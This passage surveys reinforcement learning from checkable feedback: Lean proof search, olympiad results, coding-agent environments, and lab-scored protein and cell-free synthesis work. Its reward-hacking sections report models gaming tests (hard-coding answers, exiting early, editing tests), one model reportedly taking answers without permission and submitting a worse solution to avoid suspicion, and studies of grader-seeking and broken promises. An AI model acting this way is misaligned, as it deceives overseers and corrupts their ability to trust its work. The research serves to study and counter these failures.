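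Guo and colleagues had tried a tree search for DeepSeek-R1 without success, partly because text has so many possible continuations. The number of possible tactics is also unlimited, but Lean immediately rejects invalid ones and shows exactly what remains to be proved, whereas a model reasoning in ordinary text gets neither kind of feedback.

AlphaProof looks for either a proof or a disproof of each statement, because automatic translations are often subtly wrong. Kevin Buzzard gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so the statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A system that could only prove statements would never succeed on this one, but a system that also looks for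 disproofs can find the counterexample and learn from it despite the translation error.

When the search succeeds, the proof becomes new training data, and the network learns to predict the proof's tactics and the depth remaining at each goal. This is again a form of expert iteration. Kripner and Straka also remove tactics a proof does not need. Their program deletes a tactic, has Lean check the rest, and keeps the shorter proof if it still works. In one run, this shortened 59% of the proofs with more than one tactic.

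Unlike a Go program in self-play, a theorem prover has no opponent of its own strength, so its training problems have to be chosen for the right difficulty. NanoProof, like AlphaProof, practises less on theorems it has proved several times in a row and on theorems it has never proved, which leaves more practice for those it can prove only some of the time.

NanoProof solved 50.8% of the test problems in miniF2F, a set of formalized competition and undergraduate mathematics, with up to 16 attempts at each. It used less than one ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computation. The best provers of 2025 scored far higher, and one solved 99.6%, but they started from large pretrained language models.

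### Training on variants of a single problem

AlphaProof has no proof to learn from when it never solves a problem. For the hardest problems, it therefore uses what Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning. It generates millions of variants of the problem, tries to prove or disprove them, and trains on the proofs it finds. It then tries the original problem again with the adapted network. Lean users in a Zulip Chat Archive (2024) discussion compared this to solving a problem for n = 1, 2 and 3 in the hope of getting ideas for the general case.

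Most of the systems described so far stop learning before they are tested. AlphaProof continues to learn during the test by training on variants of the problem it is trying to solve. The variants need no answer key because Lean can score proofs of problems that nobody has solved before. The method is slow, and it works only if some of the variants are easy enough to solve and close enough to the original problem to help.

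### The 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading mathematics competition for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof and a separate geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four problems and scored 28 of 42 points. A gold medal required 29 points, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached.

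Several people and programs contributed to the result:

| Task | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Translating the problems into formal language | people |
| Guessing the answer, where a problem asked for one | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Algebra, number theory and combinatorics | AlphaProof, which solved three of five problems |
| Geometry | AlphaGeometry 2, which solved the one problem |
| Awarding points | the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers |

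AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. It failed on both combinatorics problems. The systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days for the others, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. In the weeks before the contest, AlphaProof had trained on millions of problems. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, put the training at tens of thousands of TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips), far beyond a typical university's budget.

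Four of the problems required an answer as well as a proof. According to a passage from the Nature paper, quoted by a reader in Wieser (2025), *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, Gemini 1.5 Pro generated hundreds of candidate answers with the help of Python programs and some hand-written examples. It found the right answer to all four. One was Problem 5, a combinatorics problem that AlphaProof then failed to prove. A program that checked only final answers would have counted that problem as solved.

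The result is strong evidence that a system can learn to find difficult proofs from a checker's feedback, but weaker evidence that it can compete under the same conditions as students, who read the problems themselves and have nine hours in total.

### What a proof checker cannot score

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement means what its author intended. A mistranslated problem still provides practice during training, but at the Olympiad it would have led to a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Even standard tests contain such errors. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) cites an audit of the Lean version of miniF2F that found systematic differences between the formal and informal statements. A common check is to have a language model translate the formal statement back into English,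 but Ju and Dong warn that this can miss subtle discrepancies.

Some problems are hard to state in Lean because Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. Chen and Jiang say that DeepMind used a separate system for olympiad geometry because Mathlib's support for it was too limited for AlphaProof. Buzzard mentions a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem, that needs over 10,000 lines of code in addition to Mathlib.

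The reward also doesn't measure importance. A trivial identity with a one-step proof scores higher than a deep theorem with a long one. Chen and Jiang argue that novelty is hard to quantify, partly because it depends on what mathematicians already know and partly because the value of an idea may become clear only decades later. AlphaProof therefore depends on people to pose worthwhile problems. It can generate variants of those problems, but its score doesn't favour useful new concepts.

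A checker can also have bugs. Kripner and Straka found that a widely used interface to Lean accepted some invalid proofs, so they checked every finished proof again as a separate file. Bugs are more dangerous when the checker's verdict is used as a training reward, because a proof that exploited a bug to prove a false theorem in one step would earn the highest possible reward. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that the number of bugs found in Lean's kernel, the small program that has to accept every proof, spiked in 2026. Breitner had not seen an AI agent exploit such a bug without being asked to.

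### Informal proofs at the 2025 Olympiad

A year later, DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard without formal proofs. An advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think, a mode for long reasoning, solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO and scored 35 points. Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad* notes that it worked in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. It therefore didn't need the translation by hand or the days of computation that AlphaProof had needed.

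Other entrants still used Lean. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports that the start-up Harmonic published formal proofs for five of the six problems and that ByteDance's system solved four. People again had to rewrite the questions for these models.

Training a model to write informal proofs requires a different scorer. Researchers behind OpenAI's 2025 Olympiad model told Scientific American that numerical answers are easy to check, while a proof may be mostly correct and still contain errors. One solution, described in MiniMax's *MaxProof*, is to train a second language model to judge proofs and use it in reinforcement learning. MiniMax reports that its M3 model passed the human gold-medal threshold on the problems of the 2025 IMO and the 2026 US olympiad. An AI judge can read any written mathematics, even if Mathlib lacks the definitions, but it may reward a persuasive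 error, as AI judges did in the experiments on other tasks.

### Computer-checked proofs in 2026

Formal checking has become more prominent since then, often for purposes other than training. Ju and Dong describe a system that gives an existing coding agent, Claude Code, access to Lean and a search engine for theorems. It solved every problem in the 2025 Putnam Competition, a contest for university students. Lean's error messages help the agent correct a proof without changing the model's parameters. In other projects, a model first finds an argument in ordinary language, and Lean then checks it.

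Some of these projects started from a proof that people had already found. Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026 followed a 1995 account of the original proof, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026). The formalization was 13 million lines long, and Buzzard could compile it only after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

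A paper can come with Lean code that does not prove its main theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with some Lean code, but Buzzard estimates that for 38 of 290 results the code did not state the main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. For one paper, on an algebra question that had been open since 1960, the code proved only a corollary. Three papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

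The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, passed much stricter checks. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November 2026 after months of work with the company's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Readers did not have to trust his translation of the problem, because Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*.

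The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Dozens of people had compiled it, and two independent tools confirmed that its final theorem exactly matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of them have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, assuming that standard set theory is consistent.

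These checks came after the proof was complete. They show that the hypothesis is true, but not how Anthropic trained Claude or whether the rewards included Lean's results. AlphaProof is the clearer example of learning from a proof checker because DeepMind has described how verified proofs changed the network.

The checks also did not require anyone to understand the argument. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge released no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) has since used three AI systems to draft a 265-page guide in the style of classical number theory. The guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but still relies on the Lean code for those.

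## Coding agents: attempts scored by running software tests

Few computer programs come with a proof of correctness. Developers instead write automated tests, which run the software on particular inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A test covers only the cases its author thought of, so passing it is weaker evidence than a proof that Lean accepts. But programmers have been writing tests for decades, and a computer can run them without human involvement. AI developers use these tests to train coding agents, models that carry out a long series of actions with tools instead of writing a single answer.

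### How a repository becomes an environment

An environment is a task together with the tools, starting state and scorer that a model needs to practise it. Hall (2026), in *There is no posttraining data commons*, divides a practice task into four parts, each with a counterpart in software:

| Part | Counterpart in software |
|---|---|
| World | a repository (a project's code and its history) at one point in time, with the other software it depends on |
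| Intent | a bug report, or the description of a proposed change |
| Tools | a command line, a file editor, a compiler |
| Grader | the project's tests |

The model's environment is a container, a package that holds the repository and everything needed to run it. A training program can start a copy of the container, let the model change anything inside, then delete the copy and start another in the original state. The container also prevents the model's mistakes from affecting other computers, provided that nothing inside it can reach them.

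The tests usually come from the programmers who fixed the bug, who often add a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code. The environment's builders return the repository to its state before the fix and hide these new tests, called Fail2Pass, from the model. They also select older tests that passed both before and after the fix, called Pass2Pass, to catch changes that break something else.

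### One attempt, from bug report to test result

Take an invented function that calculates how many pages a list needs. It divides the number of items by the number per page and rounds down. A user reports that with 25 items and 10 per page, the last five items never appear. An attempt might go like this:

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the repository for the page calculation | one match |
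| 2 | Open the file | `return items // size` |
| 3 | Write and run a script with 25 items | 2 pages, which confirms the bug |
| 4 | Change the line to `return items // size + 1` | file saved |
| 5 | Run the script again | 3 pages |
| 6 | Run the project's visible tests | a test with 30 items fails, with 4 pages instead of 3 |
| 7 | Change the line to round up | file saved |
| 8 | Run the script and the tests again | everything passes |
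| 9 | Submit | the attempt ends |

After each action, the environment adds the result to the text the model reads before choosing its next action. Once the model submits, the scorer runs the hidden test with 25 items and the older test with 30. Both pass, so the reward is 1. An agent that submitted after step 5 would have fixed the reported bug but still received 0, the same reward as an agent that changed nothing.

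### DeepSWE

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes an open system of this kind, built with the Agentica team. The developers started with Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. This model already had a mode for extended reasoning, so it was not a base model. They trained it further with reinforcement learning alone, adding no example solutions of their own.

The agent trained on about 4,500 tasks from the R2E-Gym collection. It had four tools: a command line, a search function, a file editor and a submit command. Each training step used 64 tasks with eight attempts at each, so 512 containers ran in parallel. An attempt earned 1 if the changed code passed every test in a selection of Fail2Pass and Pass2Pass tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise.

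The algorithm was a modified GRPO. The update skipped the tokens of tool results within an attempt, such as error messages, because the model did not write them. The developers also dropped the penalty for drifting from the starting model and the division by the standard deviation. Each attempt's baseline was the average reward of the other seven attempts. If two of eight attempts pass, a passing attempt has a baseline of 1/7 and an advantage of 0.86, and a failing one has a baseline of 2/7 and an advantage of −0.29.

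The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real Python projects. The developers removed practice tasks that came from the same repositories.

| Model and method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Before this training, one attempt | 23% |
| After training, one attempt | 42.2% |
| After training, best of 16 attempts as chosen by a trained judge and generated tests | 59% |
| After training, at least one of 16 attempts correct | 71% |

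The rise from 23% to 42% took 200 training steps, or about 100,000 attempts. The full training run used 64 Nvidia H100 chips for six days, roughly 9,200 GPU-hours, which is less than a tenth of what was used to train R1-Zero. The 59% result requires making 16 attempts per task and selecting one, so 42.2% is the fairer measure of the effect of training. A smaller model, Devstral-Small, scored 46.6% on one attempt with different agent software.

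Together AI also reports changes in behaviour, which it describes as anecdotes. The agent began to consider unusual inputs and to look for existing tests that its change might break. It often used about 2,000 reasoning tokens to locate a fault but only 100 to 200 for routine steps, such as scrolling through a file.

In one variation, the developers first fine-tuned the model on attempts by Claude models, and 100 steps of reinforcement learning then brought no improvement. In another, they trained the model on two other collections of tasks, which helped little because the model often failed all eight attempts at a task.

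### One score for a long series of actions

In its evaluation, DeepSWE could use up to 100 steps and 64,000 tokens per task. Giving every token in an attempt the same advantage is a bigger problem when attempts are this long. An agent might fix a bug in its first ten steps and then alter unrelated files at random. If the tests still pass, training reinforces the random edits as much as the fix. Together AI found that such habits accumulate until performance collapses.

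To remedy this, the developers excluded from the update every attempt that ended by reaching a limit on length, steps or time. An agent that makes a working change by chance but doesn't notice and never submits it therefore gets no credit. In a comparison on a 14-billion-parameter model, this prevented or delayed the collapse. It also shortened the reasoning at each step while the number of steps grew. However, the model learns nothing from failures caused by running out of time.

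Long attempts also make each round of training slower, and expensive processors may sit idle until results arrive. DeepSWE's developers cut off any attempt that took more than 20 minutes to generate. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, notes that tasks in which an agent operates a computer's screen often last several hours.

Restoring the starting state requires its own infrastructure. DeepSWE's training run and the experiments run alongside it created thousands of containers at a time, which crashed the software managing them. The developers had to spread the containers across a cluster that could grow beyond 1,000 processor cores, with copies of the starting states on each machine's local disks. Patel and AJ add that an environment must recover from crashes, respond quickly and keep working when a model uses up all the memory.

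### Tasks that a model can repeat cheaply

In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why AI had progressed much faster at programming than at operating ordinary websites, though success is easy to check in both. He argued in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast) that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that developers can run many attempts in parallel against a simulator that behaves the same way every time. Developers can give a thousand agents identical copies of a repository, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents practising the same purchase. Andrej Karpathy, in a passage quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2025), had similarly said that an environment has to be resettable, efficient and rewardable.

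Developers can build copies of common websites and applications, but this takes a lot of work. Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to do more of that work, so slow progress at computer use may be temporary. He sees no similar solution for training AI to start a business, win a court case or run an election campaign. One attempt may take years, and nobody can replay it a thousand times with small changes to learn which action mattered.

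The comparison with websites isn't a controlled test of this idea. Dwarkesh Patel gives two other reasons for the slow progress: models see less good visual material in pretraining, and video fills up the input a model can take in at once. AI companies are also betting that practice on enough repeatable tasks will produce general skills that transfer to unrepeatable ones. If they are right, a model would not need to practise elections to give good advice about them. Patel considers it an open question how far these skills will transfer.

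One alternative he discusses would let a model learn more from each experience. A model that has worked on a project for a week has the whole history in its context, and it can serve as a teacher for a copy without that history. The teacher grades every token the copy writes, as a stronger model did for Qwen3, so training needs no final score. This works only if the model has drawn the right lessons from its week of work.

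### The supply of practice tasks

Pretraining used a vast body of text that people had written for other reasons. Hall argues that reinforcement learning has no similar public collection to use, because it needs tasks rather than documents. A human task is hard to recreate, because the situation changes as the person acts and people don't write down most of the information needed to reconstruct it. Software is the main exception, since programmers routinely record old versions of their code, the reasons for changes and ways to test them.

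Even there, turning records into tasks is wasteful. Hall traces what happened when researchers made the original SWE-bench from 12 Python projects:

| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Proposed changes collected | just over 90,000 |
| Accepted changes that were linked to a bug report or request and altered a test | 11,407 |
| Changes whose old software could still be rebuilt and tested | 2,294 |

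OpenAI later hired 93 Python developers to review 1,699 of the tasks. They flagged more than two-thirds for vague instructions, unfair tests or other serious faults. An unfair test rejects correct work, for example because it requires a function name that isn't in the bug report. OpenAI kept 500 tasks as SWE-bench Verified, but a later audit found that about a sixth of those were broken too.

Developers have since automated much of the work. The research group GAIR used a team of AI agents on a cluster of 64 machines to explore repositories, write the instructions for building each container and prepare the scripts that evaluate a solution. The result, OpenSWE, has 45,320 environments. The project's own description, *OpenSWE*, compares it with earlier collections:

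| Collection | Repositories | Containers |
|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym (subset) | 10 | 2,400 |
| SWE-Gym | 11 | 2,400 |
| SWE-rebench | 3,500 | 21,300 |
| Scale-SWE | 5,200 | 100,000 |
| OpenSWE | more than 12,800 | 45,320 |

Scale-SWE is larger, but its makers released only part of it, while GAIR published all of OpenSWE's environments and evaluation scripts. The growth from ten repositories to thousands weakens Hall's claim for software, but much less for other kinds of work. It's unclear how many automatically built tasks would pass a review like the one by OpenAI's developers. Models trained with OpenSWE solved up to 66% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but they were trained by supervised fine-tuning, so the score doesn't show how well the environments work for reinforcement learning.

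### Passing the tests without solving the task

The bug report about missing pages mentions 25 items, so an agent could guess that the hidden test uses the same number. It could then write "if there are 25 items, return 3" and leave the rest of the function unchanged. The hidden test and the older test would both pass. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the scorer's designers did not intend.

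Other exploits target the scorer itself. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives a one-line Python example, `sys.exit(0)`, which ends the program before the test has compared any results and returns the exit code that normally signals success. Patel and AJ report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests instead of the program. They also describe a robot arm that had to put a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block upside down.

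Unlike a reward model that misjudges an answer, a test program correctly reports that the tests passed, but passing them doesn't guarantee that the task is done. A designer can fix a loophole after discovering it, but a model with a command line has a huge number of possible actions and may find others.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects several cases of stronger models finding subtler exploits. In tests by the evaluator METR, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in it than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. A Claude Mythos model gained access to the correct answers without permission, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if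 anyone checks".

### From cheating on tests to other misbehaviour

Reward hacking, where a model learns to fool tests, can lead to other misbehaviour too. According to a summary by Højmark and colleagues, a November 2025 study by Anthropic and similar work found that training on overt reward hacking made models misbehave more on prompts unlike those in training. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because nobody trained the models on the other misbehaviour.

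Højmark and colleagues attribute the spread to models treating the grader's approval as a goal distinct from doing the task properly. Each successful exploit strengthens both the particular trick and whatever more general tendency produced it. If that tendency is to seek approval by any means, it can affect behaviour unrelated to programming. In Anthropic's study, telling the model during training that the cheating was allowed, a technique called inoculation prompting, partly reduced the spread.

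### Does longer training make models side with the grader?

A model can exploit a loophole without any idea of what a grader is. Højmark and colleagues use the term "reward-seeking" for the broader behavior of forming a belief about what the grader rewards and acting on it. This is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims for a high score behaves exactly like one that does what its developers intend.

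To separate the two, the researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and OpenAI gave models false beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented memos, articles and papers in which the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. A second copy learned the reverse. The documents described only what each side preferred, not how AI models behave, so there was no behaviour to imitate. The measure is

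gap = log-odds(double quotes, if the grader wants them) − log-odds(double quotes, if the leadership wants them)

The log-odds of a rate p are log(p / (1 − p)). A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Telling the model only the grader's preference had not worked, because the model might assume everyone else wanted the same. Stating the preferences in the prompt would also have been risky, since a capable model might recognize the test.

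Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right target in nearly every comparison, except that the user-pleasing model still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and EU law. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the gap changed comparatively little. The shift towards the grader was clear on two of the four main tests, but results on the other two were mixed.

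Preferences about quotation marks are harmless, so a further experiment set honesty against finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to complete the work. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
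| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern. The late version's honesty seems to have depended heavily on whether it believed honesty would be rewarded.

Højmark and colleagues checked several other explanations, including that later versions were better at absorbing the documents, and found none sufficient. The small change in the comparisons without a grader also counts against the absorption explanation. Training to reward hack also raised the average shift towards the grader, from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, another open model.

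*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on the published versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3's training differs from o3's in many ways, so the failed replication doesn't show what made o3 change.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, explain how reinforcement learning can spread a trait that the reward never mentions. They show that the change follows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For the simple method of training only on successful attempts, it reads:

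change in a trait's share = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

Suppose that in 20 of 100 attempts the model reasons about what the grader will check, and 60% of those attempts pass, compared with 40% of the other 80. That makes 12 + 32 = 44 successful attempts, 12 of which have this trait. If the next version of the model reproduces the mix among successful attempts, the trait's share rises from 20% to 27%. The reward depends only on passing, but the trait becomes more common because attempts that have it pass more often. In experiments with GRPO, the equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes.

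Van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce a related framework in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026). It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

An invented case shows why. Suppose a local habit that works in only one environment starts in 10% of attempts there, while reward-seeking starts in 0.1% of attempts everywhere. Each update on an environment raises the log-odds of any strategy that succeeds there by 0.01, relative to strategies that fail. The table shows the result of 1,000 updates:

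| | All updates on one environment | Updates spread over 100 environments |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds gained by each local habit | 10 | 0.1 |
| Log-odds gained by reward-seeking | 10 | 10 |
| Final share of the local habit | 99% | under 1% |
| Final share of reward-seeking | 1% | 96% |

The calculation assumes that local habits do not transfer and that reward-seeking works everywhere. A real model could also learn an honest strategy that works everywhere, such as understanding the request and checking the result, and variety would favour that too. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, similarly found that enough additional variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out rarer.

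*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, points out that reward-seeking is only one of several motives that training might favour equally, and that it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

### Countermeasures

The most direct way to reduce reward hacking is to fix the environment. According to Patel and AJ, Anthropic reduced it significantly in Claude 4 by improving its environments, clarifying the reward and monitoring training, but they give no figures. Better tests can also help. For Datacurve's DeepSWE benchmark (unrelated to Together AI's agent of the same name), people wrote a checker by hand for each of 113 tasks, according to Epoch AI. The checkers test what the finished program does, not whether it matches a particular solution.

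Developers can also predict which behaviours will spread. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a replicator equation, a formula from population genetics in which a behaviour's log-odds change in proportion to its advantage in reward. The equation, with a constant fitted to one training run, predicted the gains in each part of the reward across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. In the report, changes to the reward function also accurately predicted when misbehaviour would be suppressed.

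The equation shows why making cheating rare before reinforcement learning starts is not enough. If the log-odds of an exploit rise by 0.01 per step, an exploit that starts in 10% of attempts reaches 50% after 220 steps, and one that starts in 0.1% reaches 50% after about 690. Reducing the initial frequency a hundredfold therefore only roughly triples the delay. A reward that penalizes the exploit makes its log-odds fall.

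Developers use inoculation prompting to limit the damage from any remaining loopholes. In an example from *Shallow Beliefs*, the prompt tells the model that the training run is meant to find weak environments, so reward hacking is helpful. Because the prompt permits cheating, rewarding it should be less likely to teach the model to cheat against instructions. Developers remove the prompt after training.

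*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested this with supervised fine-tuning. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen-2-7B, on solutions that passed tests by hard-coding the expected results, and tried four prompts that told it to care only about passing the tests. Two of the prompts left the model better at the task than before training even when every training example was hard-coded, and all four did when half of the examples were correct solutions. The model could learn the format of a good answer from the hard-coded examples without making a habit of hard-coding.

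Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog cites separate work showing that inoculation prompting can also mitigate reward hacking during reinforcement learning. But it warns that it can be hard to tell in advance which prompt will work, and that longer training sometimes weakens the effect. Højmark and colleagues call the protection partial and cite evidence that inoculation prompting can still lead to undesirable behaviour. Fine-tuning on synthetic documents is not a substitute, since *Shallow Beliefs* found that it did not prevent emergent misalignment from reward hacking.

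Reward-seeking may be harder to remove than any single exploit. Developers usually correct a wrong goal by adding training cases where it leads to different actions than the right goal, but a model that predicts its grader correctly will take the rewarded action in those cases too. Monitoring what a model writes may also miss reward-seeking. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training attempts, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

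## Laboratory work: attempts scored by physical experiment

A laboratory measurement can reveal a fact that nobody knew, such as how brightly a new protein glows, so a model that learns from measurements can acquire information that no text contains. A test program, by contrast, scores attempts using rules that someone has already written down.

The disadvantages are that biological experiments take time and money, and that repeating one rarely gives exactly the same number. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) contrasts biology with mathematics and physics, where researchers can often evaluate ideas without physical experiments.

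Experimental results can improve a model's proposals in two ways, which people often confuse. Reinforcement learning uses the results to change the model's parameters, so the model makes different proposals afterwards even if its prompt doesn't mention the experiments. In guided search, the parameters stay fixed and a program puts earlier results into the next prompt. Without those results in its prompt, the model would propose the same things as at the start.

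### RLXF: a protein model trained on measurements

Proteins are chains of amino acids. There are 20 standard kinds, so a program can treat a protein as text with a 20-letter alphabet. A protein language model learns to predict missing or upcoming letters in natural proteins. In their review *Steering generative models for protein design*, Stocco, Garibbo and Ferruz (2026) point out that such models rarely propose anything unlike what evolution produced, while engineers often want properties that are rare in nature. Supervised fine-tuning on good examples helps, but it doesn't teach the model how much better one example is than another.

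Philip Romero's research group developed Reinforcement Learning from eXperimental Feedback (RLXF) to train a protein model on measured differences. Its main test was CreiLOV, an algal protein that glows without oxygen. The measurements probably came from *Deep Mutational Scanning of an Oxygen-Independent Fluorescent Protein CreiLOV for Comprehensive Profiling* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2023), which reports reliable scores for 2,185 variants with one changed amino acid and for 165,428 combinations of 20 selected mutations. So many variants can be scored because a machine can sort cells by brightness, and DNA sequencing then shows which variants are in each group.

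RomeroLab's *Reinforcement Learning from eXperimental Feedback (RLXF)* describes how measurements became a reward:

1. Several small neural networks learned to predict the logarithm of a variant's brightness from its sequence. These were the reward models.
2. A search program made random mutations and mostly kept those that raised the predicted brightness. This produced a small set of promising sequences.
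3. ESM-2, a protein language model with 650 million parameters, learned from these sequences by supervised fine-tuning.
4. ESM-2 then proposed variants of its own, the reward models scored them, and PPO updated its parameters.

This is the same arrangement as in InstructGPT, with measurements in place of human comparisons.

The group then tested five-mutation designs in living cells. Blalock, Seshadri and Romero report in *Functional Alignment of Protein Language Models via Reinforcement Learning with Experimental Feedback* that training increased the share of designs that worked and were brighter than CreiLOV, and that the brightest showed about a 16-fold increase in fluorescence. The abstract of a longer account, *Functional alignment of protein language models via reinforcement learning*, calls the group's best designs the most fluorescent CreiLOV variants reported to date but doesn't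 repeat the 16-fold figure. It also reports improvements over the pretrained models in five protein families. Brightness in living cells depends partly on how much of the protein each cell makes, so the gain per molecule may be smaller.

### A predictor in place of the laboratory

None of the attempts in the PPO stage needed a new experiment, because the reward models scored them. This was fast and inexpensive, but the models had to make predictions far beyond the data. There are about 430 trillion ways to change five of CreiLOV's 118 amino acids, and Chen and colleagues measured fewer than 170,000 variants. Two mutations that each help alone can also do harm together, which is hard to predict without measuring similar combinations.

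Reinforcement learning can exploit such a predictor just as it exploits a model of human preferences. *Iterative attack-and-defend framework for improving TCR-epitope binding prediction models* did this deliberately with programs that predict whether a receptor on an immune cell will bind to a given molecular fragment. A generator learned to produce biologically implausible sequences with high predicted binding, which exposed weaknesses in the predictors. RLXF uses several reward models, but they may all make the same mistakes, as a panel of AI judges may.

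A more reliable remedy is to test designs in the laboratory. Designs that a predictor rates highly but that fail in an experiment are especially useful, because they show where the predictor is wrong. *Efficient, Few-shot Directed Evolution with Energy Rank Alignment* describes a loop in which a model generates proteins, experiments are used to rank them, and the model is fine-tuned on the rankings. The evaluation used five sets of protein variants whose activities were already known. Stocco and colleagues consider the biggest limit on these methods to be the lack of good ways to score most properties of interest.

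### GPT-5 in Ginkgo's automated laboratory

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used guided search to minimize the cost per gram of protein made by cell-free synthesis. In this method, an extract from broken-open cells makes protein in a mixture of DNA, salts, amino acids and energy sources. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* how GPT-5 designed mixtures, robots prepared them, and instruments measured how much of a fluorescent test protein each one made.

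Each plate had 384 small wells, enough for four copies of 78 mixtures along with controls. A program first checked that the robots could carry out each design. The results went back to GPT-5 as data files, which it used to plan the next round without needing any change to its parameters.

| Round | Mixtures tested | New in this round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,502 | designs based only on what GPT-5 already knew |
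| 1 | 1,656 | results from round 0 |
| 2 | 3,586 | extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 3,211 | internet access, a rival group's preprint, and improved DNA and cell extract |
| 4 | 4,244 | results from round 3 |
| 5 | 7,809 | a different scoring method, based on a rubric |

Smith and colleagues report 29,527 different mixtures in six months, slightly more than the sum of the rounds. The best mixture made protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the rival group's $698. It produced 27% more protein per litre, and a litre of the mixture cost about 23% less.

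It is unclear how much of this gain came from GPT-5's use of the results. The largest improvement came in round 3, after people had changed the DNA and the extract and had given GPT-5 the rival's recipe. But GPT-5 had suggested several of that recipe's important ingredients before it saw the preprint. The $698 figure came from the rival's publication, not from a side-by-side test.

In early plates, copies of the same mixture varied by more than 40% of their average. GPT-5 reported this in its laboratory notes, and staff changed the ingredient solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately. The typical variation fell to 17%.

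Variation matters because a search picks the highest scores, which are often high partly by luck. If all 78 mixtures on a plate were equally good, with 17% variation and four copies of each, the best average would still be about 20% too high. With 40% variation, it would be almost 50% too high. Smith and colleagues therefore retested some of the best mixtures in larger containers.

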